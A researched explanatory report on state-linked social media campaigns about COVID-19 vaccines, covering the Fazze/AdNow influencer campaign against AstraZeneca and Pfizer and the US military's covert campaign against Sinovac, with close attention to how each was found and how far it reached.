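# State-linked influence campaigns about COVID-19 vaccines on social media: the documented cases, how they were found, and how far they reached

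## Why states competed over COVID-19 vaccines, and what counts as a state-linked campaign

During 2020 and 2021, several governments, and firms and networks with ties to them, used social media to promote their own COVID-19 vaccines or discredit those of rivals. Some did so openly, through state broadcasters and embassy accounts. Others concealed their role. The US military secretly campaigned against the vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac, and Fazze, an advertising firm operating mainly from Russia, offered influencers money to attack the AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines. Many people with no sponsor were also talking about vaccines at the time, some with hope and others with hostility.

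### The vaccine race

Russia moved first. Its health ministry approved Sputnik V, a vaccine from Moscow's Gamaleya Institute, on 11 August 2020 after less than two months of human testing, according to DW's *Russia approves world's 'first' COVID-19 vaccine, Putin says* (2020). The large final-stage trials, which show whether a vaccine works, had not finished. President Vladimir Putin announced the approval on television and said one of his daughters had already had the injection. Rudnitsky (2020), in *Vladimir Putin says his daughter has received Russia's first approved COVID-19 vaccine*, called the announcement a "propaganda coup". Kirill Dmitriev, head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, spoke of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, according to SHINE's *Russia first to approve vaccine for coronavirus*.

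Three months later, on 9 November 2020, the American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced that their vaccine had succeeded in a large trial. US regulators authorised the first vaccines for emergency use in December. China approved its first on 30 December. Gigitashvili and Ponce de León (2021) began their count of Chinese posts from that date in *Russia and China employ state-funded media and diplomatic Twitter accounts*, their report for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence campaigns.

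The Philippine regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 14 January 2021, AstraZeneca's on 28 January, and then Sinovac's, according to SunStar's *First batch of Covid-19 vaccine arrives in Philippines*. But Sinovac's doses arrived first, on 28 February, as a donation from the Chinese government. The director of a Manila hospital received the country's first official injection the next day, according to the Philippine government's Presidential Communications Office (2021).

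### What a government stood to gain

One reason states competed was money. On the day Russia approved its vaccine, Dmitriev was already citing requests from abroad, and by February 2021 Mexico had signed a contract for 24 million doses of Sputnik V. Russia could not make the vaccine fast enough to meet demand. According to the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2021), the Russian wealth fund pushed for production under licence in other countries while accusing the EU of delaying approval and of running a smear campaign on behalf of Western drug companies. The EEAS argued that these accusations helped to explain away the shortage of doses. The EEAS represents one side of the dispute, so its account of Russian motives deserves some caution, but the commercial interest is clear, since a buyer who distrusts one vaccine may order another.

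Diplomatic standing mattered at least as much, and for China probably more. President Xi Jinping promised in May 2020 that a Chinese vaccine would be a "global public good". That July the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, said in a speech that he had made "a plea" to Xi for early access, and vowed to stop challenging China's expansion in the South China Sea, where the two countries have rival claims. Days later China's foreign minister granted the request. Reuters reported this sequence in an investigation that TimesLIVE published in full as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The sequence shows why American commanders, who had long counted the Philippines as an ally, took an interest in where its vaccines came from, though it does not prove a bargain.

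China and the United States also blamed each other for the pandemic. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American service member had brought the virus to Wuhan, or that it came from a US Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. President Donald Trump responded by calling it the "China virus". A government accused of causing the pandemic could repair its reputation by sending vaccines to other countries, which gave its accusers a reason to disparage those vaccines.

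Poorer countries had little choice among the competitors. The Philippines had no capacity to make vaccines. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, put Americans first and set no limit on what companies could charge developing countries for the leftover doses. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, told Reuters that the arrangement "sucked most of the supply out of the global market". COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines with countries that could not outbid the rich ones, was meant to make up the shortfall, but *CoronaVac rollout begins; AstraZeneca delayed* reports that a February delivery of 117,000 Pfizer doses to the Philippines was late. The Philippines was the last country in Southeast Asia to receive any doses, according to Rappler's *Philippines receives first COVID-19 vaccine delivery from Sinovac*.

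Sinovac's vaccine remained the main one in the Philippines for about a year, until American vaccines became widely available in early 2022. For much of that time, a Filipino who refused it might have had no other vaccine to take, which made campaigns against a single brand more serious than ordinary attacks on a commercial rival.

### The vocabulary of influence campaigns

An influence campaign is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, and its messages may be true or false. A campaign is state-linked if a state body runs, funds or directs it, or if other evidence connects it to a state body. That evidence can be strong or weak, and attribution, which means finding out which person, firm or state was responsible, is often the hardest part of an investigation. Messaging is overt if it carries its sponsor's name, as an embassy's posts do, and covert if the sponsor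 is hidden.

Covert campaigns usually need fake accounts, whose operators pretend to be someone else. A bot is an account that posts wholly or partly by software, and it need not deceive anyone. An embassy account that schedules its posts automatically is a bot of sorts. A troll is a person who uses an account to deceive or provoke others, in these cases usually for pay. People confuse these terms. For example, when X, formerly Twitter, removed accounts that reporters had connected to the US military campaign, it described a coordinated bot campaign, although TimesLIVE describes soldiers and contractors running such accounts.

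Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, uses its own term, "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which avoids some of this confusion. Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) applies it to groups that work together to sway public debate for a strategic purpose and rely mainly on fake accounts to do so. The definition depends on how the accounts behave, whether or not their posts are accurate. When the company finds such a network, it removes the whole network at once, which is called a takedown, and often publishes its findings. It takes its broadest measures only against foreign and government operations, removing everything on its platforms that belongs to the operation or to the people and organisations behind it. The sponsor can be from the same country as the audience. In the month that Facebook removed Fazze's accounts, it also removed a network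 that people linked to Myanmar's military had aimed at the public of Myanmar.

Organic content, by contrast, is posted by real people or groups acting on their own account, with no hidden sponsor. Much vaccine-sceptical content, meaning anything that raises doubt about vaccines, is organic. Some of it is true, as is some of the material in state campaigns. Early in 2021, for example, Norway reported deaths among elderly people who had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Norway had begun vaccinating in nursing homes, whose residents were among the frailest people in the country, so some deaths would have followed any injection by coincidence. Judging the vaccine's effect requires comparing the deaths with the number expected in the same weeks without it. According to the EEAS, Chinese official channels and pro-Kremlin media publicised the deaths and disregarded this kind of context, and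 some of the coverage misrepresented the original reports. Without that context, even a story that was accurate in every sentence could give readers a false idea of the risk.

### When governments paid influencers to promote vaccination

Neither payment nor persuasion is enough to make a campaign covert, and public health campaigns help test where the line falls. In April 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) launched *We Can Do This*, a national campaign to increase confidence in the vaccines. *The Initial Relationship Between the United States Department of Health and Human Services' ...* (Williams, Kranzler and colleagues, 2023), written by people who worked for HHS and its contractor, lists "influencer engagement" among the campaign's channels but does not mention payment. *COVID-19 Information on HHS's Public Education Campaign* (2022), an audit by the Government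 Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, reports that HHS's public affairs office led the campaign, that a consulting firm called Fors Marsh Group carried it out, and that the firm's invoices came to nearly $295 million by November 2021.

Several US states openly paid influencers to promote COVID-19 vaccines. Colorado offered them $400 to $1,000 a month, depending on how many followers they had, according to Axios' *Colorado is paying social media influencers to tout COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). The Los Angeles Times' *Can social media influencers change vaccine skeptics' minds?* (2021) profiled one of Colorado's recruits, a small-town police sergeant with 650,000 followers on a Spanish-language Facebook page. Michigan spent $217,000 of federal money on a similar program, according to Michigan Public's *To reach vaccine hesitant moms, health officials turn to influencers*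 (2022).

Fazze also offered money for messages about vaccines, but the American states put their names on the posts. Colorado's influencers used the label "paid partnership with Colorado Dept. of Public Health and Environment", as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted in *White House taps influencers to promote COVID-19 vaccinations*, and a Michigan post carried the tag #ad and the health department's handle. The White House had enlisted more than fifty influencers of its own, but the firm could not tell whether anyone had told them to disclose the connection.

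American law on government publicity draws a similar line. In 2004 the Department of Education paid a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote a school reform law without making sure his audiences knew about the payment. GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) ruled that this was "covert propaganda", and that concealing or failing to disclose the agency's role was a critical element of the offence. In a related ruling on ready-made television news items, GAO rejected the defence that the items contained only facts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, arguing in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* that material with an undisclosed government source breaks the rule only if it advocates a viewpoint. An appeal to get vaccinated is advocacy, so one that did not disclose its government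 source would probably break the rule on either reading. However, the prohibition covers only publicity within the United States, so it does not limit what an agency may tell Filipinos.

European law is less settled. *Sponsored by the State* (Annabell, Goanta and colleagues, 2025) found that influencers who work for governments fall outside two sets of EU rules, because consumer law covers the promotion of goods and services and the regulation on political advertising exempts official information.

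A labelled campaign can still be inaccurate. In October 2024, Republicans on a House of Representatives committee accused the *We Can Do This* campaign of misrepresenting the science, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS misrepresented science of COVID-19 vaccines in PR campaign* (2024). This was a partisan judgment of a rival administration, but the public could debate the accusation because people knew whose campaign it was.

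### Measuring an audience

Reach is the number of people who saw a message. Impressions count showings, so a person who sees the same advertisement twenty times adds one to its reach and twenty to its impressions. Engagement covers likes, shares, comments and similar responses. Williams and colleagues report an estimate by the measurement company Nielsen that *We Can Do This* reached more than 90 per cent of US adults on television and digital channels between April and September 2021, an average of 20.9 times each. Sponsors can get such figures for advertising they buy, but outsiders studying a covert campaign seldom can, so they tend to use engagement or follower counts instead. Neither is a reliable substitute, because most people who read a post do not respond to it, and fake accounts can like and share one another's posts.

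### The main cases

The table covers the cases with the clearest sponsors or targets. There are also the networks of Chinese spam accounts that researchers call Spamouflage, which were discovered through their public posts, and the open messaging of Iranian state media.

| Sponsor | Target vaccine | Audience | Period | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazze, a marketing firm operating mainly from Russia (covert) | AstraZeneca and Pfizer, disparaged | Mainly India and Latin America; to a much lesser extent the United States | Late 2020 and spring 2021 | Influencers it had approached went public; Facebook then investigated |
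| US military (covert) | Sinovac and other Chinese vaccines, disparaged | The Philippines, Central Asia, the Middle East | Spring 2020 to mid-2021 | Current and former officials spoke to Reuters, whose findings TimesLIVE carried in 2024 |
| Russian state media and embassies (overt) | Sputnik V, promoted; Pfizer and AstraZeneca, disparaged | Latin America above all; also Europe and Africa | From summer 2020 | Public from the start; Gigitashvili and Ponce de León counted the posts |
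| Chinese state media and embassies (overt) | Sinovac and Sinopharm, promoted; Western vaccines sometimes disparaged | Asia above all; also Africa, Europe and Latin America | Studied from 30 December 2020 | Public from the start; Gigitashvili and Ponce de León and the EEAS analysed the content |

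## An advertising firm in Russia paid influencers to attack AstraZeneca and Pfizer

Fazze's methods are unusually well documented because the agency sent written instructions to people who did not want the job. It called itself a "marketplace that connects bloggers and advertisers", according to Campaign Asia. In May 2021 it offered to pay YouTubers in France and Germany to tell their viewers that Pfizer's vaccine had a high death rate, and two of them made the offer public. Journalists soon connected Fazze to AdNow, an advertising company run largely from Russia. Facebook then found an earlier, unreported campaign by the same network against AstraZeneca's vaccine. It is still unknown who paid for the work.

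### Chimpanzee memes in Hindi and Spanish

The attack on AstraZeneca began late in 2020 with two batches of fake Facebook accounts. Facebook thinks they probably came from account farms, businesses that create accounts in bulk, in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The accounts' operators pretended to be in India and at first posted a little harmless material about Indian food and Hollywood actors, presumably to give the accounts some history.

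In late November the operators used some of these accounts to publish on sites where anyone can post, including the blogging platform Medium and the petition site Change.org. Their articles and petitions, in English and Hindi, accused AstraZeneca of manipulating its trial data and using an untried technology. They addressed one petition, dated 25 November, to the World Health Organization.

In December fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram began to promote these pages and a large number of memes. All the memes falsely suggested that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees, and many used scenes from the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*. The vaccine does use a chimpanzee adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause some colds, to carry genetic instructions into human cells. Its developers had disabled the virus so that it could not multiply.

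On Facebook, each fake account typically posted three to six memes, usually in Hindi, with a link to one of the planted articles or petitions. Hardly anyone liked the memes, and some real users made fun of them. When one person mocked a post, three of the fake accounts replied to criticise that person. On the page of a group called Texans for Vaccine Choice, two fake accounts talked to each other under an unrelated post.

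Most of the campaign's posts were on Instagram, where about 10,000 posts carried its hashtags between 14 and 21 December. The hashtags included #AstraZenecakills and its Portuguese equivalent, #AstraZenecamata. Facebook found no sign that anyone had used the English ones on Instagram before. Most of the fake accounts posted the hashtags dozens or hundreds of times in quick succession, probably using software.

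The operators were careless with languages. For the first three days, most of the posts with Portuguese hashtags had memes in Hindi. On 17 December the operators switched to Spanish memes but kept the Portuguese hashtags, one of which would be a misspelling in Spanish. One fake account posted a Spanish meme with a comment in Hindi. These mistakes suggest that the operators were working through a list of target countries and couldn't read the languages.

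During the same weeks, a handful of health and wellbeing influencers posted Instagram stories with the campaign's hashtags and links to its petitions. Facebook thought it very unlikely that they had found this material on their own, and concluded that Fazze had probably approached them, as it approached others the following May. That inference is reasonable, but Facebook published no evidence of an offer or payment from December. The Instagram spam ended on 21 December. The Facebook accounts continued at about one post a week until 6 January 2021.

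### A table of deaths and a supposed hack

The network became active again on 14 May, this time targeting Pfizer. Within about 90 minutes, three articles appeared on Medium, Reddit and a site called Ethical Hacker. Each said that hackers had broken into AstraZeneca and included a blurry screenshot of a table in which Pfizer's vaccine had a far higher "casualty rate" than the others.

Four days later one of the operators used a fake Facebook account to register on a British forum for medical students, and posted what was supposed to be the whole stolen document, a 12-page comparison of COVID-19 vaccines. The next day other websites published more articles, which cited those of 14 May as their source. The fake accounts started posting links on Facebook only after that, in groups and on pages about health and news.

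Ben Nimmo, who led Facebook's investigation, called Fazze's campaign a "disinformation laundromat", according to The Moscow Times' *Facebook Closes Russia-Based Coronavirus Disinformation Laundromat* (2021). Money launderers pass cash through a series of businesses to obscure where it came from, and Fazze did something similar with a claim. A reader who checked the later articles would have found that they had a source, without learning that Fazze had planted it. An influencer could then cite the articles to viewers who already trusted them.

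Fazze's brief to influencers linked to a story in the respected newspaper Le Monde about a data leak from the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator. Haynes and Carmichael (2021) reported for the BBC in *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot* that the story was genuine but contained nothing about vaccine deaths. An influencer who followed the brief would have left viewers thinking that the death figures came from that leak.

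The leak from the regulator was real, but AstraZeneca was probably not hacked. According to The Daily Beast's *Russian Vax Disinfo Push Used 'Every Trick in the Book'*, a Russian news outlet that obtained the full document reported that AstraZeneca had shared it with regulators in the EU and Russia. If so, quite a few people had copies, and any of them could have passed one on. Facebook could not establish how Fazze got it.

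The table was worthless as evidence about vaccines. Like the coverage of the Norwegian deaths in Chinese and pro-Kremlin media, it ignored how many people would have died anyway. More people in the countries concerned had also received Pfizer's vaccine than the others. Dividing the deaths by the number of people vaccinated would not have solved the problem because, as Meduza's *Act like you have the passion* (2021) explained, different vaccines had gone to different age groups, over different lengths of time and in countries with different death rates. For example, two equally safe vaccines might each go to 100,000 people. If one group lives in nursing homes, where 1,500 of them would have died in the following month anyway, and the other works in offices, where 10 would have, a table like Fazze's would make the first vaccine look 150 times as deadly.

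### What Fazze asked influencers to do

Léo Grasset, a French science YouTuber with 1.2 million subscribers, received his first email from Fazze on 19 May. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, published parts of the correspondence. The firm's representative, who called himself Anton, said there was no product to advertise and that Grasset only had to share some information. He wanted the job done within a week and said money was no object. Haynes and Carmichael report that the fee was 2,000 euros. Grasset told the Associated Press that the video was to last 45 to 60 seconds (Klepper, 2021, *Facebook bans firm behind COVID-19 vaccine smear campaign*).

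The written brief told influencers not to use the words "advertising" and "sponsored video", to "act like you have the passion and interest in this topic" and to "present the material as your own independent view". They were also to say that the mainstream media were deliberately ignoring the information, according to DW's *COVID disinformation campaign targeted BioNTech-Pfizer*. Fazze told them to use ordinary hashtags such as #covid19. The made-up hashtags used in December had attracted almost nobody, and Facebook thought the aim was now to blend the videos into the general conversation about the pandemic.

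Colorado and Michigan, by contrast, required the influencers they paid to label their posts. The secrecy was illegal in France and Germany, where influencers must disclose sponsorship.

Fazze used a cheaper method to reach Americans. The Daily Beast found Facebook accounts, apparently based in India, posting the same table and links in comments on American pages. One commenter advised people to read an article before they decided to "vakinize". The accounts targeted a news page for The Villages, a large retirement community in Florida, and a COVID-19 page run by a television station in Mississippi, which had one of the lowest vaccination rates in the country.

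### How two refusals led to 308 accounts

Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, had received a similar offer. He and Grasset pretended to be interested so that Fazze would tell them more. Grasset asked who the client was, and Anton replied that the client preferred to stay anonymous. When Grasset pointed out that hidden sponsorship broke YouTube's rules, the emails stopped.

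Drotschmann tweeted about his offer on 18 May and Grasset about his on 24 May, according to Campaign Asia. Fazze first approached Grasset the day after Drotschmann's tweet, which suggests that the firm hadn't noticed it. The day after Grasset's tweet, Fazze closed its website and made its Instagram account private, according to The Irish Times' *Influencers say Russia-linked PR agency asked them to disparage Covid jab*. Most of the planted articles disappeared by the end of the month, and staff deleted their LinkedIn profiles.

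The remaining traces linked Fazze to another company, AdNow. Fazze had given its address as 5 Percy Street, London. None of the 177 companies that had registered there was called Fazze, but one was AdNow, which had used the address until June 2019. A French journalist, Antoine Daoust, found a job advertisement that described Fazze as part of AdNow, and employees who listed both companies on LinkedIn. When Haynes and Carmichael emailed the people who had approached Grasset and Drotschmann, the messages bounced back from AdNow's domain.

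People inside the business confirmed the connection between Fazze and AdNow. A former employee told Meduza that he had applied for a job supervising foreign bloggers, and that his trial task was to send out letters on behalf of Fazze. AdNow Technologies formally hired him. Ewan Tolladay, one of two directors of AdNow's British arm, told the BBC that Fazze was a joint venture between his fellow director, the Russian Stanislav Fesenko, and another person whose identity he did not know. Tolladay denied any part in the campaign and said he had not heard of the contract until the story broke. The two men's accounts, together with company records and evidence from a mail server, leave little doubt that Fazze belonged to AdNow.

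After reading public reports about Fazze's activity on other sites, Facebook searched its own platforms, where it could see more than reporters could. It found the accounts behind the American comments and, through them, the chimpanzee memes of the previous December. Its automatic systems had already disabled some of those accounts for spamming, but Facebook recognised the campaign only after Drotschmann and Grasset had spoken out. In July it removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts, banned Fazze, and warned people it believed the agency had contacted.

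Facebook did not publish the technical evidence that ties the accounts to Fazze, so outsiders have to trust it for some of this. They need to trust it much less for May 2021, because the Daily Beast's reporters found the American comments themselves, and the links matched those in Fazze's brief. The AstraZeneca phase depends far more on what Facebook reported. I see no reason for Facebook to have invented it, but there is no leaked brief from 2020 to compare with the posts.

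At least four more people in France and Germany said publicly that they had turned Fazze down. The German journalist Daniel Laufer identified two influencers who may have accepted, an Indian YouTuber who usually made jokey videos about cars and dating, and a Brazilian prankster with more than three million Instagram followers. Both had promoted things for Fazze before, and both posted out-of-character videos with the campaign's message and links. They deleted the videos after Laufer contacted them and did not answer his questions. Neither has admitted taking money, so the evidence of payment is circumstantial, though hard to explain in any other way. Other influencers may have accepted without anyone noticing, since those who did had reason to keep quiet.

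### How many people saw it

Almost nobody responded to what Fazze itself posted. Its Instagram posts received a total of about 1,000 likes, or roughly one for every ten posts, and most had none. The most popular post on one of the hashtags got five likes. The English petition on Change.org had about 550 signatures when Facebook published its report in August 2021, and the Hindi one had fewer than 900. In May the operators made only a few dozen Facebook posts, which drew almost no reaction. Facebook found no spending by the operators on vaccine advertisements.

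About 24,000 accounts followed at least one of the Fazze network's Instagram accounts, the largest figure Facebook gave for the network. Follower counts are a poor guide to reach, though, and Facebook did not say how many of the followers were real people. Even if all of them were real, the total would be less than a fiftieth of Drotschmann's YouTube audience, which shows why Fazze wanted to hire people like him. "Really, it was an influencer operation, rather than just an influence operation," Nimmo told reporters, according to CyberScoop's *COVID-19 social media disinformation campaign sought to exploit TikTok, Instagram influencers*.

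Facebook said that the influencers' posts attracted "some limited attention" but did not say how many views they received. The campaign used more than a dozen platforms, and Facebook could measure only its own. A single video by the Brazilian prankster could have reached more people than all the memes and petitions together. The campaign's use of fake accounts clearly failed on Facebook and Instagram. The campaign probably failed overall too, but nobody has published the figures needed to be sure.

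### AdNow's connections

AdNow sold online advertising, much of it for doubtful products. RFE/RL's *Meet The Murky Russian Network Behind An Anti-Pfizer Disinformation Drive In Europe* described a group of related companies with a reputation for selling dubious nutritional supplements and spreading malware. The former employee who spoke to Meduza said that he mostly offered foreign bloggers work promoting food supplements and online games, for 25,000 roubles (about $340) a month. He resigned in December 2020, the same month as the chimpanzee memes. On his account, Fazze was an ordinary but seedy marketing business that might treat a vaccine smear like any other job.

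AdNow's link to Russian politics is Yulia Serebryanskaya, who owned its Russian unit until 2018. By her own account, she had headed the advertising section in the political department of United Russia, the ruling party, and had worked on election campaigns for Dmitry Medvedev and Vladimir Putin. She did not reply to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, or to Meduza. Her career shows that she knew people in the party, but neither outlet found evidence that anyone in the party or the government ordered the campaign.

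The table of deaths is a more specific clue. Meduza reported that the official Sputnik V Twitter account had published a table with almost exactly the same numbers on 23 April 2021, three weeks before Fazze's articles appeared. The font was also the same. The account belongs to the Russian wealth fund that sells the vaccine, and the fund credited the research to its own Twitter team. But the tweet was public, so Fazze could have copied the table without contacting the fund, and RFE/RL found no indication that the fund was involved in the campaign.

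Chimpanzee images had also appeared before Fazze used them. On 13 September 2020 Dmitry Kiselyov, a presenter on Russian state television, warned viewers about AstraZeneca's "monkey" virus and showed images much like the later memes, according to Meduza's *You damn, dirty apes*. Sputnik V uses human adenoviruses, and its sellers presented this as an advantage. In October The Times of London reported that similar memes were circulating in countries where Russia hoped to sell its vaccine. Fazze may have worked for the same people or borrowed an idea already in circulation.

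Some of the clues look deliberate. The planted articles imitated a Russian hacker writing in broken English, and the operators used throwaway accounts on Reddit and Medium, as did Secondary Infektion, an earlier campaign that researchers suspect was Russian. Jack Stubbs of Graphika, a social media analysis firm, saw the resemblance, but The Daily Beast reported no evidence of a link, and the style could have been copied.

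### What the timing suggests

Both phases coincided with regulators' decisions. In December 2020, Fazze was posting memes in Hindi while India was considering AstraZeneca's vaccine, and in Spanish when Argentina authorised it on 30 December. In May 2021, the EU and Brazil were considering Pfizer's vaccine for adolescents, and Pfizer was in talks with India. The languages used make the December match fairly persuasive.

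The campaign's timing matches regulators' decisions less closely than it first appears. Fazze stopped posting on 6 January, about a week and a half before Brazil authorised AstraZeneca's vaccine. It began targeting Americans with claims about Pfizer on 14 May or later, after US regulators had approved the vaccine for adolescents on 10 May. Such decisions were also so common that a campaign in almost any month would have coincided with one. The Philippines alone authorised two vaccines within a fortnight in January.

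If the timing was deliberate, the client probably wanted to affect approvals or sales. Fazze attacked AstraZeneca's vaccine in December and presented it as the safer choice in May. That makes little sense for a client selling it, but would suit one selling a third vaccine. Russia fits that description, as do the Chinese manufacturers, and a private client with a grudge or an investment is also possible. Omid Nouripour, a German Green politician, therefore went too far when he told the BBC that only the Kremlin stood to benefit.

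### The search for the client

Russian officials have denied running such campaigns, but only in general terms. In October 2020, a month before the first Fazze posts that Facebook found, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said "Russia is not misinforming anyone." In July 2021, the Russian embassy in London told the BBC that Russia had no interest in undermining vaccination, including with Pfizer's vaccine.

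French and German authorities opened investigations, and Facebook said in August 2021 that it did not know who had commissioned the work. A client who hires an outside firm is likely to stay unknown, since the client's name need not appear on anything the public sees. A contract, a bank transfer or a witness who dealt with the client could identify them. Tolladay said he could not name the client, and Fesenko did not respond to reporters.

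Tolladay had said that AdNow's British arm and Fazze would both close, but AdNow itself kept operating. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that it had moved to Bulgaria and was placing advertisements on Romanian sites that supported Călin Georgescu, a far-right presidential candidate. Romania Insider's *Călin Georgescu's campaign for Romanian presidency supported by pandemic-era Russian disinformation network* (2024) reports that AdNow's new owner, a Georgian citizen, denied involvement in any Russian disinformation campaign. Its headline treats Russian responsibility for the vaccine campaign as settled, but the article offers no new evidence about who ordered it. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026) says only that AdNow was "reportedly suspected" of taking part in Russian campaigns during the pandemic.

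The most recent evidence strengthens the link between Fazze and Serebryanskaya. In November 2026, journalists from seven countries, working with the research group CheckFirst, reported technical connections between websites associated with her and Neurostart, an agency that works with European bloggers. Old IP address records also led them to Fazze's domain, according to The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026). These records are better as supporting evidence than as proof, because unrelated websites can share an IP address if they rent space on the same server. The findings concern who ran Fazze, and the journalists did not name the client who hired it in 2020 and 2021.

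## The US military's campaign against Sinovac, revealed by insiders

The US Defense Department has admitted that it criticised Sinovac's vaccine to Filipinos, but only after current and former officials described the campaign to Reuters, which published its investigation on 14 June 2024. Reporters interviewed more than two dozen people, including military contractors and outside researchers, and saw internal documents. The insiders could explain why commanders wanted the campaign and who had objected to it, which nobody could have learned from the posts. But Reuters did not name them, and the department has denied responsibility for some of the posts Reuters published.

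### The order that let commanders bypass embassies

The military calls its attempts to influence foreign audiences psychological operations. In Korea, Vietnam and Kuwait, these often meant dropping leaflets to confuse enemy soldiers or persuade them to surrender. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon began trying to change opinion across whole regions by setting up front news outlets, paying prominent local people and sometimes funding soap operas. By 2010 it was also using fake social media accounts, according to TimesLIVE.

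In peacetime, commanders needed approval from embassy officials before they ran a psychological operation in a country. Three former Pentagon officials told Reuters that this requirement often kept the military from responding quickly to Chinese messaging. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department when they targeted those two countries. Neither Esper nor the Pentagon has published the order, so outsiders know about it only from officials.

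Congress changed the law in the same year. Section 1631 of the annual defence act, reprinted in U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, affirms that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations "in the information environment", even far from any fighting, and classes them as traditional military activities. Nakashima, in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*, reported for the Washington Post in 2022 that the change allowed the military to run such operations without intruding on the CIA's authority over covert action. A defence official told the paper that combatant commanders "got really excited".

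However, Section 1631 does not allow commanders to ignore embassies. It created an adviser whose duties include coordinating with the State Department, and it requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees every quarter on all its clandestine information operations. It is not publicly known whether those committees heard about the vaccine messages.

### Six diplomats object

General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to answer Beijing's messaging about the pandemic. According to three former Pentagon officials, he wanted people in Southeast Asia to know where the virus had come from and to doubt vaccines that were still untested. Other commanders feared that Chinese aid would draw Cambodia and Malaysia closer to Beijing. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! there was a fear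 in Washington "that they were going to lose the Philippines".

At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region opposed the plan in Zoom calls with the Pentagon. They argued that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear or anger. "We're stooping lower than the Chinese," one recalled. Another worried about the alliance with the Philippines, because President Duterte had threatened to cancel an agreement on the legal status of American troops there. The Pentagon saw declining American influence in the country as a reason to act.

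Before Esper's order, these objections might have stopped the campaign. Instead, it began in the spring of 2020. Soldiers and contractors ran it from MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, where the military has its psychological operations centre. The main contractor was General Dynamics IT, a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer General Dynamics.

### Accounts that posed as Filipinos

Former officials who knew about the Philippine operation described its accounts to Reuters, and reporters then searched X for accounts that matched. They found at least 300. Almost all dated from the summer of 2020 and used the slogan #Chinaangvirus, Tagalog for "China is the virus". A typical tweet from that July read: "COVID came from China and the VACCINE also came from China, don't trust China!" It included a picture of a syringe beside a Chinese flag and a chart of rising infections. Another post called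 Chinese masks, protective equipment and vaccines fake. These early posts appeared months before Sinovac's first doses reached the Philippines in February 2021.

This way of identifying accounts could have picked up ordinary users. Many Filipinos were already suspicious of China, partly because of the dispute over the South China Sea, and any of them could have used the hashtag. But after reporters asked X about the 300 accounts, the company examined their activity and its internal data, concluded that they belonged to a coordinated campaign, and removed them. That makes it much less likely that Reuters had found only unconnected users. Reuters did not report that X had found out who was coordinating the accounts, so the link to the Pentagon depends on the former officials' descriptions.

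### Pork-gelatin messages for Muslims

Three former military officials told Reuters that officers at US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East and Central Asia, started their own version of the campaign. By the summer of 2020 it had moved to what TimesLIVE calls "darker messaging". Some vaccines contain gelatin made from pigs, and Muslims were debating whether the Chinese ones did and whether Islamic law would forbid them. Sinovac said it used no pig material. Many religious authorities said a vaccine with pork gelatin would be permissible anyway, because it would save lives.

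The military's accounts stated as fact that China's vaccine contained pork gelatin and that China was hiding it. In April 2021, one of them asked whether people could trust a country that "tries to hide that its vaccine contains pork gelatin". One meme showed a pig made of syringes. Another showed a Chinese flag hanging like a curtain between women in hijabs and pigs stuck with syringes. The audience for the second image included people in Uzbekistan, which took part in trials of Chinese vaccines and distributed tens of millions of doses.

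The evidence about who ran these accounts is stronger than in the Philippine case. According to a company document that Reuters reviewed, X's internal investigation identified more than 150 fake accounts that Central Command and its contractors operated from Tampa. X relied on IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, and on browser data, which can indicate that one computer is logging in to several accounts. Such data can indicate that accounts supposedly belonging to dozens of people in Central Asia are run from one place in Florida. A later Pentagon audit also supports X's conclusion. According to a person with direct knowledge of it, the audit found that General Dynamics IT had done too little to hide where the fake accounts came from. Reuters did not report how many of the accounts X identified had posted about vaccines.

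Some later coverage mixes up the two sets of accounts. For example, *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* attributes the gelatin claim to the accounts that posed as Filipinos. In the Reuters investigation, the gelatin posts came from Central Command and were aimed at Muslims elsewhere. Such posts would have been an odd choice for the Philippines, where most people are Catholic.

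### Facebook warns two administrations

Facebook noticed the military's accounts while the campaign was still new. In the summer of 2020 David Agranovich, its director for global threat disruption, warned Christopher Miller, a Pentagon official whose office oversaw policy on influence operations, that if Facebook could find the accounts, America's adversaries could too. One person, summarising Agranovich's message for Nakashima, said, "Guys, you got caught." Sources told Reuters that Facebook also objected to the content, because the military was spreading misinformation about COVID-19.

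The military replied that many of the accounts were used for counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop its COVID-19 propaganda, and some of the accounts stayed active. Miller then moved to another agency. Nakashima reports that the Trump administration ran out of time to deal with the matter after losing the November election, although Miller was acting defence secretary for its last weeks.

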